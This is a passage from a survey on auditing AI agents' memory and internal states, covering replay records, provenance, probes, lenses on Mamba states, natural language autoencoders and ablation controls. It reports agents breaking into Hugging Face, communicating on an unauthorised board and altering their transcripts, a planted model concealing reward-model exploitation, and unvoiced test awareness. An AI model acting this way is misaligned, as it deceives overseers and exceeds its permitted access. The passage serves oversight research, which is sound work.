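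A hash function makes this harder. It reduces any amount of data to a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, that changes completely if one bit of the data changes. The developer could fingerprint the state after every token and send the fingerprints to an outside party as the run proceeds, which would take 3.2 megabytes for 100,000 tokens. An auditor could later recompute the states and check their fingerprints against the ones sent. The replay must be bit-exact, because a harmless rounding difference would change a fingerprint as much as a forgery would.

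*ReplayAudit* (2026) combines sealed records with selective replay for outsourced fine-tuning, where a customer pays someone else to train a model further. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as test-time training does. On models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, replay reproduced all 2,100 evaluated training steps bit for bit. One run had 300 steps in 60 intervals between saved checkpoints, so each check had to cover only a few steps. Deterministic arithmetic made training 9 to 11 per cent slower in these runs, with almost no effect on accuracy.

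Selective replay saves work but can miss falsified intervals. An auditor who replays 10 intervals out of 200, chosen at random, has a 5 per cent chance of picking a single falsified one. If the falsification had spoiled 39 intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them would be about 89 per cent. *ReplayAudit* does not prove that every internally consistent corruption spoils the steps that follow it, so an auditor can't count on the higher figure.

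A fingerprint fixes what the numbers were without identifying which of them mattered. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, made records of states that have a known meaning and that the model provably uses. The models were tiny and did arithmetic. Given four numbers a, b, c and d from 0 to 15, they had to compute

z2 = (a + b + c) mod 16

z3 = (5 × z2 + d) mod 16

y = z3 mod 8

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. Belay built the networks so that the answer y could depend only on z3, and z3 only on z2 and d. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z2 is 4, z3 is 5 and the answer is 5. If an experimenter changes z2 to 12 during the run, z3 becomes 13, but the answer is still 5. The same question has produced the same answer by a different internal route, and nobody could tell from the answer alone.

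Trusted software recorded z2 and z3 at the points where the model used them. It turned each record into a receipt by attaching a tag computed from the record and a secret key, so anyone with the key could detect a change. Belay then attacked these receipts 9,216 times by altering, replaying, reordering, mismatching or removing them, and the verifier responded correctly each time.

Belay also used the verified value of z2 to slightly bias word choice in short written reports, then tested whether a detector could recover the value from the text. For a feed-forward network with 12,648 parameters and a transformer with 546,088, the detector recovered it in all 128 pairs of runs in an open test and all 128 in a sealed one. The wording signal is mostly of interest where a record has to travel with the text, though Belay says a separate authenticated file is simpler and gives stronger protection.

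The receipts protect against tampering after the event, but much less against a dishonest developer, because whoever holds the secret key can also issue valid receipts for states that never occurred. Belay also trained three transformers on the answers alone, without building z2 and z3 into them. All three answered every question correctly, but in the one Belay examined, the best linear probe identified z2 in only 23.8 per cent of cases. Guessing would give 6.25 per cent, and the criterion set in advance was 70 per cent. The information may have been there in a form that a linear probe can't read. A developer can seal the raw state of any model, but this doesn't show what the state contains. Without knowing where to find z2, Belay had nothing meaningful to authenticate.

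### Tracing a memory to its source

A sealed trajectory shows what the state was at each step, but someone looking into the peanut allergy also wants to know where the information came from. Ding and colleagues propose storing this provenance with every item, along with a link to the decisions the item influenced.

Suppose the assistant read a misleading web page on 3 March and noted that the user was allergic to peanuts. On 10 March it condensed its notes into a summary, and on 4 June it cancelled a grocery order because of that summary. An auditor can follow the links back from the cancelled order to the summary and then to the page. Rolling back the error means following the links forward from the page to find every note and order that needs correcting.

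If the assistant left out the source when it wrote the summary, the auditor can't trace the allergy entry back past the summary, and the developer can't tell which other entries are based on the page. The developer could still restore the state of 2 March, but that would delete three months of genuine information.

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval, but only 88 with audit and 27 with rollback. None reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues present these figures as estimates from a selected sample rather than a census. Most of their searches targeted work on governance, so the sample probably overrepresents such work.

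In a recurrent memory, the merging that caused trouble on 10 March happens at every token. The state has no place to store sources, so the developer has to log provenance separately, for instance by recording which token caused each write. To roll back, the developer could restore a state saved before the assistant read the page, then replay everything since except the page. This needs only the tokens and an occasional saved state. But the later conversation may contain the user's reactions to the false allergy ("why do you keep leaving out satay?"), and the replay would add these to a memory that doesn't contain the allergy. The replay can remove the page's direct effect on the state, but it can't show how the conversation would have gone without the page.

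### What a written memory leaves out

People can read a text memory, but when a model maintains it, the model selects what to leave out, and the loss may not be apparent until circumstances change. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ResidualAuth*, using permissions that one agent can pass to another.

In their example, an organisation authorises a manager agent, which authorises a second agent to export some data. In another version, the organisation has also authorised the second agent directly. The second agent may export the data in both cases. If the organisation revokes the manager's permission, the export must stop in the first case but may go ahead in the second. A memory that contains only "Agent 2 may export data" was accurate in both cases before the revocation, but it can't show whether the export must now stop.

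Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. If an organisation authorises the first of ten agents and each agent authorises the next, there are 45 possible shortcuts, meaning extra grants that skip at least one agent in the line. Adding any combination of them leaves everyone's current access unchanged, but a shortcut can preserve an agent's access after others withdraw their grants to that agent. So there are at least 2^45 histories with the same current access, any two of which lead to different results for some future decision. An exact memory needs at least 45 bits to distinguish them.

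That is less than six bytes, so a written memory has room for it. The difficulty is choosing which details to keep before anyone knows which will matter.

In one experiment, four open-weight models answered questions using extracts of at most 256 tokens, which a fixed procedure had made from the record of events. The questions came in pairs with identical current permissions but opposite correct answers, and a pair counted only if the model got both right. With the extracts alone, the models got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the current request, they got 15 or 16. The low scores therefore weren't caused by an inability to follow a decision once the models had it, but the experiment doesn't test how well models keep their own records.

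Choi and colleagues had models update a memory over eight rounds, seeing only their previous memory and eight new events each time. A program then rebuilt the permissions from the saved memory and tested four future revocations. Some memories could not be turned into a valid set of permissions. Others passed all four tests, but the model still answered wrongly from them. A developer who saw only the wrong answers would not know whether to repair the memory or the way the model used it. Keeping the original events next to the model's notes lets the developer tell which needs repair, and it takes little storage for the same reason that keeping tokens does.

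### What investigators had after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That summer, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done, with much less to work from than a replayable record.

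METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on text. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents used to communicate without permission. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for further data, but had no direct access to the company's infrastructure.

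Much of the investigators' work was rebuilding provenance. They traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them, and used a random sample of 100 messages to estimate how much of the board's activity was covered by the transcripts they had. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so they reconstructed approximate ones and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The agents had also altered some transcripts, though only on a small scale in the cases METR found. There was far too much to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

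The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators could not rerun an episode, look at an internal state, or change one message and see whether an agent would still have joined the attack. Henry found no uses of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report. The report's account of the agents' motives comes from what they wrote and did.

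Locking away a model that has just taken part in a break-in is a sensible precaution, but it needn't rule out replay. If OpenAI still has the weights, it could run them on an isolated machine without tools or network access, feeding in only the recorded tokens. Any gap in a transcript would limit what the replay could recover, because every later state depends on the missing part.

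## Reading what a state contains

If OpenAI had replayed the agents' transcripts on an isolated machine, investigators could have saved the model's internal state at every token. They would have needed a readout to interpret the resulting enormous array of unlabelled numbers. Readouts vary in how much detail they give, and the more detailed ones are harder to check. An auditor can use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words that a state makes the model ready to output. A natural language autoencoder produces a prose description of the state.

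### Linear probes

To build a linear probe for peanut allergies, an auditor collects saved states from, say, 2,000 users, half of whom have told the assistant about such an allergy, and labels each state accordingly. A training procedure then looks for a list of weights w and a constant c such that

w · s + c

is positive for the states of users with the allergy and negative for the rest. The assistant itself stays frozen. The auditor then tries the probe on new users, because a state has so many numbers that a probe can fit its training examples by chance.

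In an associative memory, a probe works much like a query, since both multiply the state by a list of weights. In the earlier two-write example, the additive memory ended in the state (3.6, 0.8), and a query with (1, 0) returned 3.6 instead of the stored 3. A probe trained on many such states, with the same two keys but different values, would learn the weights (1, -0.75). Applied to this state, those weights give 3.6 - 0.75 × 0.8 = 3, the stored value. A probe can recover a fact more accurately than the model's own query does, so an auditor who relied on the probe would overestimate the assistant's memory.

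A probe also needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. A probe for peanut allergies does not detect an egg allergy in the same state.

### A negative result on Mamba states

When a probe fails, the information may be missing, or the auditor may have looked for it in the wrong form. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, ran into this problem with Mamba-130M, a small Mamba model. They hoped that its recurrent state would serve as a ready-made summary of a sentence. They froze the model, took the state after the last token, and trained a small classifier on it. (The classifier had one hidden layer, so it was slightly more flexible than a linear probe.)

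In one of Wagh and Singh's tests, a classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The classifier gave the same answer for all 1,043 validation sentences, including the 322 that were unacceptable. When they trained it on the model's token-by-token outputs instead, its answers correlated at about 0.25 with the correct ones.

They attribute this to the states all pointing in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity between states averaged 0.9999 over 1,000 pairs of sentences, where 1 means two vectors have the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. A classifier that receives almost the same input every time can only learn to give the most common answer.

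I'd expect near-parallel vectors to make training harder, but they can still carry information.

The vectors (100, 1) and (100, -1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them. On a different benchmark, one of the output-based readouts that had worked on grammar averaged a similarity of 0.9999, slightly higher than the raw state's 0.9992. So the shared direction can't be the whole explanation.

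Another possible cause is that Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 numbers in each channel of a Mamba-130M layer into one before training the classifier. Mamba combines these numbers using weights that depend on the current token and act much like a query. Averaging amounts to using the same arbitrary query every time. In the two-number memory, it would turn both (3.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 3.6) into 2.2. The classifier could still tell positive from negative film reviews with 79 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50. The experiment shows that averaging is a poor way to read this model's state, but it doesn't establish what the full state contains.

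### Decoding with the model's own weights

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied a case where they knew what the state should contain. Their model is given a list of pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", followed by "B", and must output "3". They analysed a simplified Mamba with a single layer, no decay and no nonlinear steps.

The pairs form a table with one entry for every combination of key and value in the vocabulary. The model compresses this table into a much smaller matrix, which looks meaningless when plotted. Koren and colleagues multiplied the matrix on one side by the weights that turn tokens into queries, and on the other by the weights that turn the layer's output into token scores. This is equivalent to querying the memory with every possible key and recording the outputs. The result closely resembled the original table.

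The compression works because keys only need to be nearly perpendicular. A space has room for vastly more of these than of exactly perpendicular keys, and the small errors from their overlaps tend to cancel. Koren and colleagues show that, for reliable recall, the state's size must grow in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Increasing the vocabulary from a thousand tokens to a million would only double the state's size for the same number of facts.

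This decoding needs no labelled examples, but it requires a layer that takes in tokens and outputs tokens. In a 64-layer model, most layers receive their input from earlier layers and pass their output to later ones, so the auditor has to estimate what the later layers would do with a given output.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens in 2026 to provide such an estimate for transformers. For the residual stream h at some layer, the lens is the matrix

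J_h = E[∂Z/∂h]

where Z is the sum of the final layer's vectors over the text. Each entry of the matrix gives the amount by which a small change in one number of h changes one number of Z. E stands for an average over many texts and positions. A change at one token can't affect earlier tokens, so only the current and later positions contribute.

To read an activation, the auditor multiplies it by J_h and then applies the model's last step, which turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates.

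The average can be a poor guide to a particular text. Suppose that raising one number in the activation by 0.1 raises a number in Z by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The derivatives are 3 and 1, and the lens uses their average, 2, for both. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured how much such derivatives vary across 200 texts in the residual stream of Mamba-2. The average cosine similarity between the derivative matrices from different texts was 0.033 at the first layer and rose to 0.537 near the last. Wang and Reid note that these matrices measure effects at a single position, whereas the lens also includes effects on later tokens.

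Their main contribution was to extend the lens to the recurrent state s:

J_s = E[∂Z/∂s]

A state can influence the model's words through the current token's output and also through every later state. To add up these effects, the calculation runs backwards through the text. If g_t is the total effect of the state at token t, and r_t is the part that passes through the current output, then

g_t = r_t + g_(t+1) A_(t+1)

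where A is the decay in Mamba's update rule. If r were the same at every token, g would approach 10r with a decay factor of 0.9, but only 2r with a factor of 0.5. The lens therefore gives extra weight to the parts of the state that last longest. Wang and Reid also fitted a simpler version that keeps only r_t.

A state lens is large. One layer of the Mamba-2 model has a state of 655,360 numbers and a residual stream of 2,560, so the lens's matrix for that layer has about 1.7 billion entries, more than half the number of parameters in the whole model.

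### Intermediate concepts in Mamba states

Wang and Reid fitted their lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut to 128 tokens. They used no labels for the concepts they later looked for, so the lenses couldn't learn the test answers the way a probe might.

One evaluation tested whether a lens could find a concept that the model needs to reach an answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, one prompt begins "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". The answer is Canada, and the intermediate concept is Seattle. Multi-step questions like this are one of six task families; the others involve several languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word associations and typing errors.

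The lens ranks all the words in the vocabulary at each layer, and the score depends on the concept's best rank across layers. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores about 0.5, and one outside the top hundred scores 0. The score doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly. As a control, Wang and Reid shuffled the numbers in the state before applying the lens.

| Task family (Mamba-2) | State | Residual stream | Both combined | Shuffled state |
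|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Several languages | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Word associations | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state lens did better than the residual lens on all six families. The shuffled scores are low, so the lens isn't just producing common words that happen to be right. The best-rank rule gives every readout and the control 63 chances, one per layer. The result is weak for poetry, where the state score is only about 0.05 above the control.

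The size of the state's advantage depends on how one reads the residual stream. On order of operations, a tuned lens, which learns its map from data instead of using derivatives, scored 0.666 on the residual stream. This narrows the state's lead from 0.335 to 0.129. On poetry, most of the apparent benefit of adding the state to the residual readout doesn't depend on what the state contains, since adding a shuffled state already raised the score from 0.029 to 0.092.

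In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, the better of the two state lenses beat the residual lens on four or five of the six families. Wang and Reid don't claim that every difference is statistically significant. They also tested a Nemotron hybrid. Combining the state with the residual stream helped on four families there, but their readout did not include the attention layers' cache.

These results make it hard to interpret the Mamba-130M experiment as evidence that recurrent states are empty. The models differ greatly in size, but the readouts also differ greatly. The state lens gives each number in the state its own weight, and its score for typing errors falls from 0.706 to 0.040 when the numbers are in the wrong positions.

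### Content that stays in the state

An auditor also wants to know how long content remains readable. In the Space Needle example, the state lens at layer 28 of Mamba-2 ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top hundred at every layer across the tokens "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. An auditor who had saved only the residual stream at those middle tokens would have found no sign of Seattle.

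Wang and Reid also report the opposite case. Mamba-2 correctly answered 5 when asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald. The word "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end, but it never ranked in the state lens's top hundred. A concept can therefore be missing from a state readout even when the model has evidently computed it.

In a broader test, the models read lists of 80 words, and the score was the number of words from earlier in the list that appeared in the lens's top five at any layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average score was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. In one Mamba-3 trial, the score was 6 after 20 words, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after 80. Some of these words may be guesses about the next word, since a list of countries makes other countries likely.

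A second method, which breaks the translated state into a sum of word directions, found about 18.6 words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Neither method's count measures the model's memory capacity. The top-five count also depended on the number of layers read, rising from 0.3 to 7.5 for Mamba-1 when all 63 were read instead of a small selection. Pythia, a transformer, had 2.1 readable words in its residual stream, but a transformer keeps earlier content in its key-value cache, which the lens didn't read.

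For the assistant's memory, the lens would at best return single words. "Peanut" at the top of the list could mean that the user is allergic to peanuts, that she loves them, or that she once asked about peanut butter. The list also wouldn't show where the word came from. To find out, an auditor could use a method like the one in *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025), which estimates how much each earlier token contributes to a Mamba output, but this requires the original text.

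### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder can express a whole claim, such as "the user avoids peanuts for medical reasons". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude models. It uses two language models, both based on the model under study:

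1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a natural language autoencoder uses a description in place of those numbers.

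This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation between activations after this stage, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training. The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

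### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its Russian reply, and even before the prompt's most obvious cue, the word "vodka". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely mentioned any other. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence for the method because it led to a finding that anyone with the training data could confirm.

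In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness by this measure. The model never voiced a suspicion in seven of those ten. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

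Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, and pushing the model's activations towards or away from a "this is a test" direction raised or lowered it accordingly. The researchers use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspected a test. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own words did, apparently because the random sample often missed the few tokens that mattered.

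### An automated auditing test

In a more controlled test, an AI agent had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

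Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a weighted mix of learned features, gave no reliable help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not train the natural language autoencoder on the Oxford documents, but its starting weights came from the flawed model, so they already contained some information about those documents.

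The autoencoder helped agents connect a habit to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training did well without it. The results also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed references to particular biases but not to reward models.

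### Invented content

The descriptions often contain claims that are plainly false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and checking specific claims against the original text.

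An auditor may be unable to check the verbaliser's statements about an opaque memory against the original text. If the developer has kept only the compact state, there is no conversation to confirm a statement that the user is allergic to cashews. Even with the text, an auditor can check only claims about what the model read, and needs other evidence for claims about what it was thinking. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

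Other researchers question whether a good reconstruction shows that a description is informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a text can identify an activation without describing it, as a serial number identifies a car without describing its engine. It cites Chalnev's work on a closely related method, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

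*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Qwen3-8B. One of its tests is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model answered such questions in 32 wordings, given either the text or descriptions of a few activations from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. The descriptions evidently bring out information that the model's activations contain but that it doesn't readily report when given the essay itself.

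The method uses about 500 tokens to write each description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long.

### Applying the method to recurrent states

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders on residual-stream activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also trained them on residual-stream activations, using the vector at a single token. Neither study tested the method on a recurrent state.

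The state's size would be one obstacle. The verbaliser takes in a vector about as long as a token's, which would be 2,560 numbers in the Mamba-2 model, but a single layer's state has 655,360. Researchers could first shrink the state with the Jacobian lens, but they would lose whatever the lens doesn't capture. The training objective could also give too little weight to small facts. If a state held 200 facts that each accounted for an equal share of its variation, leaving out the peanut allergy would leave only half a per cent of the variation unexplained. Current autoencoders already leave 20 to 40 per cent unexplained.

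Memories that change the model's weights gradually make it different from the model the autoencoder was trained to read. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, with little loss in reconstruction. This is encouraging for small updates, but an assistant might accumulate much larger changes over months of use.

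### Asking the model about its own state

An auditor could also ask the model what its state contains. Wang and Reid tested this by adding the lens direction for a word, such as "lightning", to a model's recurrent state and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. Mamba-3 put the right word first in 49 of 101 trials, the Nemotron hybrid in 93 of 99, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none.

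The experimenters supplied the beginning of the answer, in which the model says it detects a thought about a particular word, so the model only had to fill in the word. The test therefore doesn't show that a model can notice a change by itself or report on a state nobody has altered. A simpler explanation for the successes is that a lens direction by construction makes the model more likely to say a given word, so a strong push along it might produce "lightning" in answer to any question that called for a word. Asking an unrelated question with the same injection would help to show whether the model was detecting the injected thought or was just more likely to say the word.

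## Testing whether the model uses what can be read

Even if a readout correctly finds a user's peanut allergy in the assistant's stored state, the assistant may not use it when suggesting dinner. To find out, an auditor can compare the assistant with a model that lacks the supposed memory mechanism, or change the state and see whether the suggestions change.

Convincing readouts sometimes fail such tests. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case where the Jacobian lens suggested that a model was following a particular strategy, but interventions on the same directions did not support this. The paper's own experiments concern latent thoughts, the hidden vectors that Coconut and CODI feed back into the model instead of written reasoning steps.

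### Matched controls

A matched control is a model that is as similar as possible to the model being studied but lacks the feature that researchers think produces some pattern. If the pattern appears only in the studied model, the feature probably helps to produce it, although the model may not use the pattern for anything. If the pattern appears in both models, it is no evidence for the feature. The studied model might still work as the researchers thought, but they would need other evidence to show this.

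Aswal and colleagues trained a separate set of models for each of two tasks, all based on GPT-2, a small and old language model. In the graph task, the model follows links through a network of items to reach a target. In the arithmetic task, it solves school-level word problems. Each set included Coconut, CODI and several controls.

The most important control, the pause model, goes through the same training stages as Coconut and has the same thought positions. But learned tokens fill those positions instead of fed-back vectors, so the model has no recurrence. Another control is a version of Coconut that keeps the recurrence but changes the curriculum. Coconut's training normally replaces written steps with latent thoughts in stages, but this version also draws on other stages with a probability of 0.3. The researchers also tested plain GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained to reason in writing.

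Earlier work had suggested that Coconut searches a graph breadth-first, considering every item one link away, then every item two links away, and so on. The evidence was the probability the model gave to items at each distance after each thought. At first this probability was spread over several candidates, and with more thoughts it concentrated on those that lead to the target.

Aswal and colleagues found this pattern in both Coconut and the pause model, which has no recurrence, so recurrence isn't needed to produce it. The altered Coconut does have recurrence but showed the reverse, with probabilities that started high and fell as the distance grew. Aswal and colleagues also question whether the models keep several alternatives open, because most of the probability was on items that lead to the target, whereas a search would also put some on dead ends.

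The claim about CODI was that its latent thoughts serve as a scratchpad. If a problem requires multiplying 3 by 4 before adding 5, a readout of the thoughts might contain the 12. CODI's thoughts did contain such intermediate results, but the pause model's contained them more often, even though it solved only 26.4 per cent of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8 per cent. CODI's readable results also appeared and disappeared from one thought to the next, which earlier researchers had interpreted as alternation between storing and computing. The GPT-2 trained to reason in writing showed a similar alternation. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, CODI no longer showed the alternation.

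An auditor who found the 12 in CODI's thoughts would be right that it was there. But a less accurate model without CODI's training has more such numbers in its thoughts, so the auditor couldn't infer that CODI uses them to get its answers.

### Removing the thoughts

Ablation means removing part of a state, or setting it to zero, and measuring the effect on behaviour. If behaviour changes, it depended on something that the ablation removed or disrupted. If behaviour stays the same, the model does not need that part for the cases tested.

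Aswal and colleagues made the models answer directly from the question, without the intermediate thoughts. The table shows the percentage of questions that the GPT-2 versions answered correctly.

| Model | Graphs | Graphs, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Altered Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
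| Pause model | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Without its thoughts, Coconut can still do the graph task, where it appeared to be searching, but it loses almost four-fifths of its correct answers on arithmetic. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the readouts alone. Each task had its own models, so some of the difference may come from training rather than from the task.

Removing the thoughts from the altered Coconut improved its arithmetic. The thoughts must therefore have been influencing its answers, but their overall effect was harmful.

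A large drop is also hard to interpret without a control. In the Llama versions, removing the thoughts cut Coconut's arithmetic score from 33.2 to 12.1 per cent and the pause model's from 26.8 to 3.9 per cent, even though the pause model has no fed-back vectors. Its thought positions still let the network do extra computation, and both models learned to answer only after processing their thought positions. Coconut's drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model relied on recurrence.

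### What to put in place of a state

Skipping a thought shortens the sequence the model works on. Zeroing it keeps the position but may give the model an input unlike any in its training. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, -1) from the discussion of Mamba states illustrate the problem. If only the second number distinguishes one user from another, replacing (100, 1) with zeros removes that information, but it also removes the 100 that all users' states share, which later layers may need to work at all. Replacing the vector with the average, (100, 0), would remove only what is specific to the user.

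Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, tested Switch, a model based on Qwen3-8B that reasons mostly in words but can switch to latent thoughts for a few steps. They selected maths problems that Switch had solved while using latent thoughts, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent. Replacing the fed-back vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points. Replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19.0.

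From the first result alone, a researcher would probably conclude that Switch depends heavily on the content of its latent thoughts. Yang and colleagues do conclude that the latent step performs problem-specific computation that matters to the answer. They argue that the zeroing result can't be a response to just any disturbance, because the random vectors did little harm.

That argument shows only that zeros are unusually harmful. A random vector contains no information about the problem, yet Switch still solved about nine in ten of these problems with random vectors in place of its thoughts. A better explanation is that Switch needs input of roughly normal size at these positions, whatever the problem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the one it replaces, so they share little except their length. A random vector therefore probably doesn't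 preserve "local geometry", as Yang and colleagues suggest it does.

Even the drop of 9.5 points may overstate the importance of the content, because the problems were chosen for having been solved in the normal run, and an intervention could only lower the score. Across all the test problems, Switch got 72 per cent right with random vectors, 70 per cent with the latent steps skipped and 42 per cent with zeros. The paper reports elsewhere that the same checkpoint got 72.6 per cent in normal use. The selected set may also have been very small, since 14, 2 and 4 problems out of 21 would give exactly the three reported drops.

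Switch has plenty of opportunity to compensate for a lost latent step. On problems it solved with latent steps, it averaged about seven of them and almost 1,200 tokens of written reasoning.

### Swapping states

In a state swap, the replacement state comes from another run, so the model could have reached it by itself. To test the peanut memory, an auditor would load the state of a user without allergies and keep the request for dinner ideas the same. If the assistant then suggests satay, it uses something that differs between the two users' states. To attribute the change to the allergy, the auditor would need the two users to be similar in other respects.

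If swapping two users' states doesn't change the assistant's answer, the differences between those states didn't matter for that request. This result is informative only if the two users should get different answers. If both have peanut allergies, for example, the assistant would leave satay off the menu after the swap no matter how much it relied on their states.

*PNS-Bind-25M* is a release of small models that read a stream of simulated events and answer questions about them. In the study behind it, the main models can read each event only once, so anything they remember has to be in a state of limited size. In the first experiment, the model learned through training what to write in one part of this state, while fixed rules updated the rest, which was a set of exact stores.

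A probe applied to the learned state identified the type of the previous event with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 37 per cent for always guessing the most common type. Yet swapping in the learned state from a different simulated history changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points. Seven models with four kinds of learned state all gave this result.

A further probe tested whether the same states contained the facts that the questions were about. It identified the right fact 16 per cent of the time, the same as chance. The learned state contained recent information that the answers didn't depend on, but apparently lacked the lasting facts that would have helped. Someone who saw only the first probe's results might have called the state a working memory.

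Two checks make it unlikely that this null result came from a failed swap. The states from different histories differed, with an average cosine similarity as low as 0.63 in one model. Clearing one of the exact stores lowered accuracy by at least 0.60 on the questions that relied on it, so the researchers could detect a memory that the models used.

The release also documents that, in two comparison models, the evaluation program accepted the instruction to clear the exact stores but never carried it out. Its output would have suggested that the stores were irrelevant. When the researchers actually cleared them, one model's score on the affected questions fell from 0.689 to 0.002.

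### A memory with protected slots

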